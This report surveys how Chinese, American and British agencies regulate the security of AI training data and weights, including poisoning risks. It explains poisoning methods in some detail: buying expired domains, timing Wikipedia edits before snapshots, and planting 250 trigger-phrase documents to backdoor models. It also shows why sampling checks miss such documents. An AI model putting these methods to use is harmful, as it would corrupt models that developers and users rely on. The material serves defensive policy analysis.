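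Suppose a developer wants data from a forum with 2 million posts and a news site with 1 million articles. It samples 1,000 items from each, a size the standard lets the developer choose. Staff find 30 bad posts (3%) and 62 bad articles (6.2%). The developer can collect the forum posts but must leave out the whole news site, including about 938,000 articles with nothing wrong with them.

The forum then passes its second sample, in which 3% of posts are again bad. At that rate, the forum contains about 60,000 bad posts, and the standard requires the developer to filter all the data before training. If the filters remove 54,000 of the bad posts and nothing else, 6,000 remain among 1,946,000, or about 0.3%. The standard's reference method for assessment then calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be clean. In a sample of 4,000, a reviewer would expect to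 find about 12 bad posts, and the dataset would pass with up to 160. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the data it checks must be clean.

When samples are small, whether a source passes depends partly on luck. A website where 4.5% of the pages are bad should pass, but about one in five samples of 1,000 pages would show more than 5%. The result also depends on what the developer counts as a single source. A large platform might pass as one website even if one of its forums would fail badly when tested separately.

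The rule is a reasonable way to avoid websites full of spam or pornography, but it gives almost no protection against sabotage. If an attacker posted 250 poisoned documents in the example forum, the number that planted a backdoor in the AI Security Institute's study, they would make up 0.0125% of its contents, and a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 88% of the time. A reviewer who found one might not count it, because a poisoned document can look harmless and break no law. If the reviewer did count it, it would add one to a tally that can reach 50 before the source fails.

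Other parts of the standard are better suited to countering sabotage. Developers must keep records of the data they collect themselves and get commitments about source and quality from anyone who sells them data. They must audit their code, inspect the model regularly for backdoors, and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

A companion standard covers the data in more detail. It requires developers to label every sample with information such as its web address, dataset name and user identification numbers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. These labels would help a developer find and delete everything from a poisoned website. The safety that the rules protect is again partly political. CSET notes that the standard's 2024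 draft included censorship of criticism of Party rule.

It is hard to know how closely developers follow any of this. GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so companies need not adopt it unless another rule requires it. But it supports the registration and testing of chatbots, which gives companies that want approval a strong reason to comply. CSET nevertheless doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition in Chinese AI and how quickly companies release new models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a police research institute helped draft the standard.

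### Where the MSS can reach training data

The division of labour between China's internet regulator and its counterintelligence services is clearest when a company seems to have broken a data rule. In September 2026 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was looking into the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which cited Gizmodo. The regulator was running the reported inquiry, although sending Chinese users' data to an American company could also interest a counterintelligence service.

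The boundary is not fixed, however. Article 6 of the Data Security Law has state security agencies regulate data "within the scope of their respective duties" but does not list those duties. If a regulator found signs that a foreign service had planted material in a dataset, the MSS could treat it as espionage and use its own powers to obtain the data.

China's civilian rules may make it easier for state security officers to identify some of the people behind a model's training data. A lab that follows the companion standard records where each piece of text came from and, in some cases, which user supplied it. The developer needs those records to trace poisoned data, but officers investigating a user could ask for them too.

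### Travel controls on AI staff

In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees faced travel restrictions. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and they do not establish that the MSS was behind either measure. Advice against visiting one country is also much weaker than a ban on going abroad.

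In May 2026, Bloomberg reported a stricter policy, under which top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, faced restrictions on foreign travel. InternetUA, summarising a second Bloomberg report from 28 September, dates those restrictions to the start of the year and describes a wider group that included well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies that the government considers strategic. It also says that the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chip-making now needed Beijing's permission to go abroad. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), from Slovenia, adds that even short private trips required permission, and that some leading researchers had faced travel limits for years. Both articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, which again came from unnamed people, so they don't independently confirm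 it.

*China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes new border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. The government can stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on importing or exporting technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report carried by ChinaTechNews, says the technology clause covers people "suspected" of violations, which would let officials act before proving a violation.

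The Cyberspace Administration tried to calm public worry about the rules, writing that they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. AFP called the restrictions "sweeping" in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). China's export controls will partly determine how many AI researchers the technology clause affects. In October, the government proposed extending those controls to more AI technology.

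These published rules do not confirm Bloomberg's account, because they punish actual or suspected violations, whereas the reported system requires people accused of nothing to ask permission to go abroad. The Counter-Espionage Law offers a closer legal basis. Article 33 lets the MSS temporarily bar a citizen from leaving if they might endanger national security or cause a major loss to the national interest once abroad. An engineer who knows how a leading lab trains its models could fit that description without having done anything wrong. It is unclear whether the government used this article, because InternetUA's summary attributes the restrictions only to "state bodies".

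The best-established case of 2026 came in April, when China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots. The Associated Press linked the decision to apparent concern about losing advanced technology, and Bloomberg reported that the deal also increased officials' fears that skilled people would leave.

Those fears have some basis, since the data laws do little to stop an engineer from taking know-how abroad. But permanent travel controls may drive away the people they are supposed to keep. Bloomberg's report suggested that Chinese specialists with international ambitions might have to choose between staying at home and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them.

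## The NSA's guidance on securing training data

The NSA can advise private AI labs in the United States on how to protect their training data, but the labs don't have to follow the advice. The agency has published guidance on AI security since 2024, most of it with allied agencies. *AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet from May 2025, is its most detailed guidance on training data.

### Who has to obey NSA

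The NSA's authority over computer security covers national security systems, which are government networks that hold classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the current rules and makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. When a serious threat appears, the director can issue an emergency directive ordering the head of the agency that owns the system to take any lawful action needed to protect it.

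An emergency directive can cover a system that a company runs for an agency, but the director issues it to the agency. If an AI lab runs a model on a classified Pentagon network, the director could order the Pentagon to disconnect the model, but nothing in the memorandum lets the director tell the lab how to train it. The director "may partner and collaborate" with companies and universities. American policy was similar in 1984, when a presidential directive instructed officials to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies whose security mattered to the country.

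Before the June 2026 memorandum, rules from 2022 let the director issue both standing and emergency orders to agencies. A four-member committee that includes NSA now issues the standing orders, so MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was only partly right to describe the memorandum as strengthening the director's role.

Defence contractors have closer ties to NSA than other companies do, and NSA offers them free cybersecurity resources, but binding rules are more likely to come through Pentagon contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 of the annual defence law requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering risks that include data poisoning. Section 1513 requires it to develop security requirements for buying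 AI. A lab that wants Pentagon business may therefore have to accept terms that resemble NSA's advice, though a lab that sells only to the public will not.

### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press report. *NSA AI Security Center*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes another news report that traced the decision to an NSA study, which had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The centre brought together AI security work from across the agency, as the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* explains, and Nakasone wanted it to turn foreign intelligence into practical advice.

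Congress wrote the centre into law in December 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, gives the centre two specific tasks. The first is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning attempts to undermine an AI system's security by extracting information about it or learning how to manipulate it. The second is to promote safe use of AI among defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. The centre can also take on any other function the director considers appropriate, but the section gives NSA no power over companies. The director can close the centre after three years, with a report to Congress's intelligence committees explaining why. A year later, Congress added a third task, guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*).

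The centre's publications deal mostly with using AI safely. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced an April 2024 sheet for organisations that run models built by others. The sheet on data security followed in May 2025. In December 2025 NSA joined in issuing guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. In 2026 it co-signed Australian guidance on the AI supply chain and joined in issuing the October advice on handling incidents during training and testing. NSA also tests unreleased models, which is a separate activity.

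### The May 2025 sheet

The centre wrote *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Canada had joined the 2024 guidance but did not sign this one. NSA and its partners wrote the paper mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The press release from NSA (2025) likewise names the Pentagon, national security systems and defence contractors. Neither list includes frontier labs, although some passages address companies that build large models.

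The agencies use NIST's six stages in the life of an AI system: planning, collecting data, building the model, testing it, deploying it and monitoring it in use. They then match three risks to these stages.

The first risk is the data supply chain, which matters at every stage because organisations depend on data that others collected. Poisoned data is a risk from collection onwards. Data drift matters only after deployment, when the data a model receives gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, an antivirus model trained on last year's malware will do worse on this year's.

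The agencies offer a rule for telling drift, which is normally unintentional, from an attack. Slow changes in performance are probably drift, and abrupt ones probably mean that someone is tampering. The rule is weak because drift can also be abrupt. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers overnight. The rule can also miss a backdoor, which causes no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

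The agencies' category for poisoned data, "maliciously modified data", also includes duplicates, missing labels and statistical bias, which are usually accidental. China's MSS similarly mixes sabotage with ordinary bad data. The American guidance cites a presidential order that government AI should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". But its remedies for bias are statistical, such as auditing the data and checking that it represents the subject fairly, and it does not list forbidden opinions.

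The ten recommendations cover both tampering and theft:

| Recommendation | What it involves | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Prefer authoritative sources, and log where data came from and how it changed | Integrity |
| 2. Integrity checks | Use hashes to detect changes in storage or transit | Integrity |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data and every revision | Integrity |
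| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Process sensitive data in isolated parts of a computer | Both |
| 5. Classification and access controls | Grade data by sensitivity, and usually give a system's output the same grade as its input | Both |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing | Confidentiality |
| 7. Secure storage | Use certified storage devices | Confidentiality |
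| 8. Privacy techniques | Disguise personal details, or train on separate datasets without pooling them | Confidentiality |
| 9. Secure deletion | Wipe drives before reusing or discarding them | Confidentiality |
| 10. Risk assessments | Repeat them as threats change | Both |

Most of the ten recommendations are ordinary data security, and only the first three deal mainly with tampering. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) notes that organisations could use the same practices for any sensitive data. This generality makes the advice easy to adopt but limits its use against poisoning, which Sherman identified as a problem that access controls and encryption do not solve.

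### One dataset from download to training

Suppose a university publishes 100,000 questions and answers about medicines, and a hospital wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on them. The university first computes the file's hash, a string commonly 64 characters long. Changing a single digit in one dose produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

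An attacker who broke into the university's website could replace both the file and the published hash, so the university adds a digital signature. It has two mathematically linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives to everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature.

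The hospital downloads the file, computes the hash again and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the hospital has exactly the file that the university signed. An engineer then removes 2,000 duplicates. This changes the file's hash, so the engineer signs the revision and adds an entry to the provenance record with both hashes, the date and the reason for the change. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only record, in which people can add entries but not alter or remove old ones. When training starts, the hospital's software checks the stored data again. If that check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

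With these steps, the hospital would notice if a criminal altered the file on its way there or an intruder changed it in storage. If the university announced six months later that 300 answers were false, the hospital could also look up which versions contained them and which models it had trained on those versions.

A signature does not show that the data is true or safe. If somebody planted the 300 false answers before the university signed the file, the signature would be valid and every later check would succeed. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of the 2026 supply-chain guidance, warns that the checks compare data with its source and miss any changes made before publication. A dishonest engineer at the hospital could also poison the file and sign the revision, though the record would then show whose key signed it.

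The May 2025 sheet also recommends signature types whose mathematics should resist even a quantum computer. That advice became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any signature methods are among them, but they wrote that the newer quantum-resistant standards were not affected. NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued their own joint statement.

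### Expired domains and timed edits

The sheet's most concrete evidence about poisoning comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They described two ways an outsider could add material to well-known datasets without breaking into anything.

The first exploits expired domain names in datasets such as COYO-700M, which lists about 700 million images with captions that each developer must download from the original websites. Whoever buys a site's expired domain controls what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives a different version of the data from the one the curator saw.

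"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that buying $60 worth of domains would give an attacker control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, or about 70,000 images. The information sheet from the NSA and its partners repeats the $60 figure and estimates that roughly $1,000 would be enough to poison many other datasets effectively. It omits the 0.01% figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the dataset an attacker could control for $60.

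The second method, frontrunning poisoning, exploits the schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles. These copies come out twice a month at known times, and AI developers often train on them. Volunteers usually remove a false edit quickly, but if an attacker makes the edit just before the article is copied, it stays in the copy even after volunteers correct the live page. The sheet repeats the paper's estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

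Both figures are estimates of what an attacker could have done in 2023. The researchers did not poison the datasets. They warned the maintainers, so the same attacks may now be harder or more expensive. Controlling part of a dataset also does not guarantee a particular effect on the finished model.

The agencies also adopted defences against both methods. For lists of addresses, the curator publishes a hash of each image, and developers discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This works, but it also discards images that changed for innocent reasons, such as compression by a website. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. They admit that reviewers may miss edits that look valid to a person but affect a model.

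Neither defence works for a general crawl of the web, in which a program follows links and saves what it finds. No curator has approved an original version of the pages, so there is no trusted copy to hash, and legitimate websites often change.

### The 2026 supply-chain guidance

NSA's next guidance on training data was an expanded version of existing advice on the AI supply chain from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency. The Directorate issued it in March 2026 with NSA, which did not write the main text, and agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The expanded version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), includes new sections on testing a model's performance and on quarantining data. An organisation that follows the quarantine advice keeps outside data on an isolated computer and scans it for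 malicious content before moving it to internal systems.

The guidance is for organisations that develop or use AI, and it covers models, software, hardware and outside suppliers as well as data. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies warn that some file formats for sharing models can contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file, so a downloaded model may infect a computer even if its weights are harmless. They recommend formats that store only weights, and report that these rarely have significant drawbacks. This is among the most useful advice in the document, because it takes little effort to follow and removes a whole type of attack.

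The agencies also want organisations to demand an AI bill of materials from suppliers and keep one themselves. This is a list of what went into a system, modelled on software companies' existing bills of materials. The hospital's list could include the original open-weight model and its version, the university's dataset, the software libraries and the model's known limitations. If someone later found a flaw in one of those libraries, the hospital could immediately see which of its systems used it.

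A bill of materials is only as good as the information its author enters. It can list a model's datasets without showing that they are clean. Its value also depends on detail, since an entry such as "Web crawl, January 2026" could be accurate but cover billions of pages. The agencies describe AI bills of materials as still emerging and accept equivalent documents in their place.

The guidance overstates the evidence on one point. NCSC-NZ and its partners treat it as confirmed that attackers already poison training data, citing the May 2025 advice, *AI Data Security*. But that document describes methods, costs and possible effects without naming any real attack. The guidance also refers to research from 2025 in which several organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but does not name the research or the organisations.

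### How well the advice suits a frontier lab

A hospital with one dataset from a known university could follow almost all of this advice. A frontier lab would struggle with some of it, because much of its pretraining text comes from millions of unfamiliar websites.

For web crawls, the NSA and its partners recommend checking whether sources agree. A developer might keep a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This may help with common images, but it works poorly for text. A lab could discard a good news investigation or scientific paper because it appears in only one place, and keep advertising because the Chinese marketing firms that manipulate chatbots already post the same claims across many sites.

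Another suggestion is to add more clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Later research has cast doubt on this, because the 250 poisoned documents in the AI Security Institute's study worked even on the larger models, which had trained on much more clean text. That result concerns backdoors, so extra data may still help against other attacks, such as planting false claims about a medicine.

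The agencies also propose training several models on different data and comparing their answers, since a poisoned dataset might affect only one model. This is affordable for a small model that sorts emails, but for a frontier lab, each additional model of the same size would cost about as much as the first.

The NSA and its partners call filtering data at web scale an active area of research and write that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods". They say organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. A hospital can follow that rule, but a frontier lab would have to give up much of the text its models depend on.

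The advice is more useful to a lab once it has collected its data. Hashing each page on arrival takes little computation and lets the lab detect later changes by an employee or intruder. Signatures also work well for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the lab knows who supplied them. The agencies recommend signing the data for this stage, including people's ratings of answers. If one contractor submitted hundreds of harmful ratings, signed records would let the lab find and remove them all.

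Certificates from suppliers would help less. The agencies want the makers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data, but a company that had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign that. A buyer would learn more from evidence of how the company filtered its data, which the agencies also ask for.

It is difficult to measure how many labs follow the advice. The sheet includes no request for organisations to report what they have adopted. Hashes, encryption and access controls were also standard practice long before 2025, so finding them at a lab would not show that NSA had influenced it. Detailed public bills of materials would be better evidence, because a lab has commercial reasons to keep its data sources secret. Many developers of open-weight models still do not publish their exact data mixtures, which suggests that such bills remain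 uncommon.

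## Britain: GCHQ, MI5 and the AI Security Institute

British AI companies can get security advice from GCHQ and MI5 and have the civilian AI Security Institute test their models, but both the advice and the testing are voluntary. The relevant laws deal mainly with people who steal a lab's secrets for a foreign state and with investors who want to buy the lab.

### Who does what

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that helps organisations protect their computers. In slides titled *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, it says it is the national technical authority on cyber security, not a policy department or a regulator. It can advise a lab on how to store its weights but cannot inspect or fine it.

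Section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two jobs. It may eavesdrop and hack, by intercepting signals and interfering with the equipment that produces them, and it may advise on protecting information. The original Act limited this advice to the armed forces, government departments and organisations that met the prime minister's rules. A 2016 amendment let GCHQ advise anyone, including the general public, so its mandate, which is broader than the NSA's, clearly covers helping a company that sells a chatbot.

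GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as NSA over the flaws it finds. In 2018 it published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose them. The default is to disclose, but GCHQ does not publish its individual decisions.

The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage. MI5 also protects the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad. Stealing a lab's weights for a foreign state would be espionage, and poisoning its training data for that state could be sabotage. MI5 investigates but cannot arrest anyone, so it relies on the police for that.

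In March 2023 the government set up the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) inside MI5 to advise organisations on physical security and on risks from their own staff. A lab would go to the NPSA with concerns about a job candidate or a new investor, and to the NCSC with concerns about hackers. The two agencies also jointly publish *Secure Innovation*, which gives advice to technology start-ups.

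The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and does its own research. It has no statutory power over companies, so it tests their models by agreement.

The institute has had links to the intelligence agencies from the start. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, sat on the advisory board of the government taskforce that became the institute. The institute is also a partner of GCHQ and the NCSC in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024.

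In October 2026 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), the centre draws on experts from the institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. This gives MI5 the help of people who have tested frontier models. McCallum wanted the centre to give government "a single version of the truth", because departments might otherwise offer competing views. But competing views can expose mistakes, and without them a wrong judgement by the centre could spread through the whole government.

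### Theft, sabotage and takeovers

English law has traditionally offered weak protection against the theft of information. In *Oxford v Moss*, a 1970s case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, the court held that confidential information is not property that a person can steal. On that reasoning, someone who only copies a file of weights has not committed ordinary theft, although they may have broken computer-misuse law or their employment contract.

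Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 fills part of this gap. It makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without permission if the act is linked to a foreign state. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew, or had reason to know, that they lacked permission, but they do not have to prove that the act harmed national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

Under the Act, a trade secret is information that specialists in the field do not generally know, that would lose value if they did, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. A frontier lab's unpublished weights and training methods would almost certainly qualify, but the weights of an open-weight model would not, because anyone can download them.

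If an engineer copies a lab's weights onto a memory stick for a foreign ministry, section 2 applies as soon as the copy exists, even if the police seize the stick at the airport. The section does not apply if the engineer only wanted to start a rival company. It is harder to apply when an engineer takes the file to a foreign company that also works for its government, because prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer was acting for that government or meant to benefit it. Distillation fits the offence poorly, since the provider willingly gives its customers the answers they use to copy its model.

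Section 12 of the Act also makes sabotage an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Its definition of damage includes altering information, so it could cover someone who poisoned a dataset for a foreign state to harm Britain. But prosecutors would need to find the person responsible, which is difficult when the poison is a few anonymous web pages.

An investor who wants a lab's secrets could try to buy the company. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lists 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, in which both British and foreign buyers must notify the government before completing a deal that raises their stake above 25%, 50% or 75%. A fund that increases its share of a British AI company from 20% to 30% therefore needs approval. Without approval, the deal is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

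The regulations that took effect in January 2022 limited the sector to companies working on AI for one of three purposes: identifying people, objects or events, advanced robotics, and cyber security. Most frontier labs would probably qualify, since their models can recognise images and find software flaws, but a company that only made an AI writing assistant might not.

The government can also examine deals that the parties did not have to report, including sales of assets such as software, databases and algorithms. This matters for AI because a buyer could acquire a copy of a model's weights without buying any shares. In July 2022 ministers used the power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A minister makes the final decision, but the intelligence agencies can advise.

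### MI5's and the NCSC's warnings

MI5's first public warnings about AI companies concerned theft. In October 2023 McCallum told the BBC that MI5 had seen attempts on an "epic scale" to gain technological secrets, including approaches to staff on LinkedIn. Mining Technology's *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5 chief* reports that Chinese spies targeted small companies as well as large ones. DIGIT, a technology news site, notes that McCallum cited AI as an example of a field where theft does more than reduce one company's profits. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned again about Chinese spies who use job sites to recruit people with sensitive knowledge.

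On 30 September 2026 MI5 published its first independent Espionage Alert. It named the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said funds academic research to improve the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 counted more than 100 UK-based academics who had contributed to projects the institute funded, on topics including AI and ways of hiding messages. MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". Outsiders cannot easily check them, since MI5 presumably relied on secret intelligence.

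The alert may make prosecution easier, although it is not itself a law. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) explains that section 3 of the National Security Act makes it an offence to act in a way that is likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help in its work, if the person knows this or ought reasonably to know it. Before September, a researcher could plausibly say they did not know who was behind the money, but that is now harder to argue. Anyone who accepts the funding also risks breaching section 17, which covers taking a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service. The same would apply to a company that ran a joint project with the institute, though MI5 addressed its advice mainly to universities.

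In October 2025, McCallum said that MI5 needed to consider future AI systems that might escape human control, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to The Independent (2025). Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that a year later his greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists could use AI to develop biological weapons. MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to improve their reconnaissance with AI, but the biological threat remained a prediction. If McCallum is right, stolen weights could be dangerous as well as valuable, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it without the developer's monitoring.

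According to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI in a speech in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She also urged developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing, though MI6 has no power to require this.

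The NCSC has concentrated on AI as a tool for hackers. It published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a forecast of AI-assisted break-ins up to 2028, and in December 2026 it confirmed the weaknesses that American labs had found in current cryptography. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies said jointly that advanced models would probably increase the risk of cyberattacks within months (*Five Eyes on AIs*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 2026). Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, said in a lecture that it had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and had linked about 75% of them to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). These incidents affected power, transport and similar services, so the figures don't measure how often AI labs have been attacked.

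### From guidelines to a European standard

The NCSC's main contribution to the security of training was *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which it led and published with the American agency CISA in November 2023. NSA and the FBI were among the partners. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. They came out before NSA's AI Security Center had issued any advice of its own.

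The guidelines cover four stages, from design to operation. Most of the advice on training data is in the development stage, where the agencies recommended that developers track and protect their datasets, record where the data came from, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. For weights, they recommended ordinary access controls and hashing the files as soon as training ends. They also wanted developers to watch for customers who try to extract a model through its answers.

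After working with the NCSC, DSIT turned the approach into a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it published on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles and covers five stages, ending with the safe disposal of old data and models. It separates things developers "shall" do from things they "should" do. The whole code is voluntary, so "shall" only marks what a company must do to properly claim that it follows the code.

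Its most useful rule on poisoning is that developers who use public data must record how they obtained it, where it came from and what they used it for. The record should include at least the web address and the time of collection. The rule is based on the assumption that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and will need the record to trace it.

China's companion standard for training data also requires web addresses. But the British code has no list of forbidden opinions, and no regulator makes chatbot approval depend on the records.

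The code is less specific about weights. Developers must put "proportionate" protections in place where the weights could be confidential, and publish hashes for any parts of a model that they share. A small company can adapt this to its circumstances, but it gives a frontier lab little guidance on how to stop a foreign state. RAND's work on weight theft was more detailed, covering measures such as shielded rooms.

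The government always intended the code to become an international standard, and submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments. ETSI released the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) notes that the standard builds on both the 2023 guidelines and the code, and that the government planned to update the code to match.

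| Document | Training data | Weights | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Track, protect and document datasets | Access controls, hashes, and monitoring for extraction | None |
| 2025 code | Record the source of public data, and guard sensitive data | Proportionate protection if confidential, and hashes for shared parts | Voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | Largely as in the code | Largely as in the code | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |

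ETSI's standard is now a European Norm, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards. National standards bodies must adopt a European Norm and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies do not have to follow it. They could still come under pressure to do so if government departments, insurers or large customers refused to deal with suppliers that did not.

Two other laws do bind developers. British data protection law requires them to secure any personal information in their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general models sold there to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on. Neither law requires a British lab to protect its weights for British national security, so a lab with poor security might not break any rule until a spy exploited it.

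### Why 250 documents can be enough

The best British evidence on data poisoning is the 250-document study that the AI Security Institute published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%.

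The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset. To allow for chance, they trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

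A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Their measure was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which is high for random words. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in every size of model.

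The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues calculated that this was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table compares the 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need if poisoning required 0.1% of the data.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
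|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens (520 billion weights, untested) | About 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

An attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the dataset, so the attacker's work stays the same while the lab collects from more and more websites, any of which might carry the poison. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or have a chatbot write them in an afternoon. Spot checks would usually miss 250 documents even in a forum of 2 million posts, and they become still less useful as the dataset grows. If the share mattered, large labs would be fairly safe, because an attacker would struggle to plant 6.5 million documents unnoticed, and a larger dataset would require even more.

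One likely reason for the result is that an unusual trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so extra clean text never contradicts what the model learns from them. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the additional data. The first reason does not apply to false claims about a well-known medicine, because accurate text contradicts them.

Two further experiments suggest that the finding extends beyond gibberish. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen.

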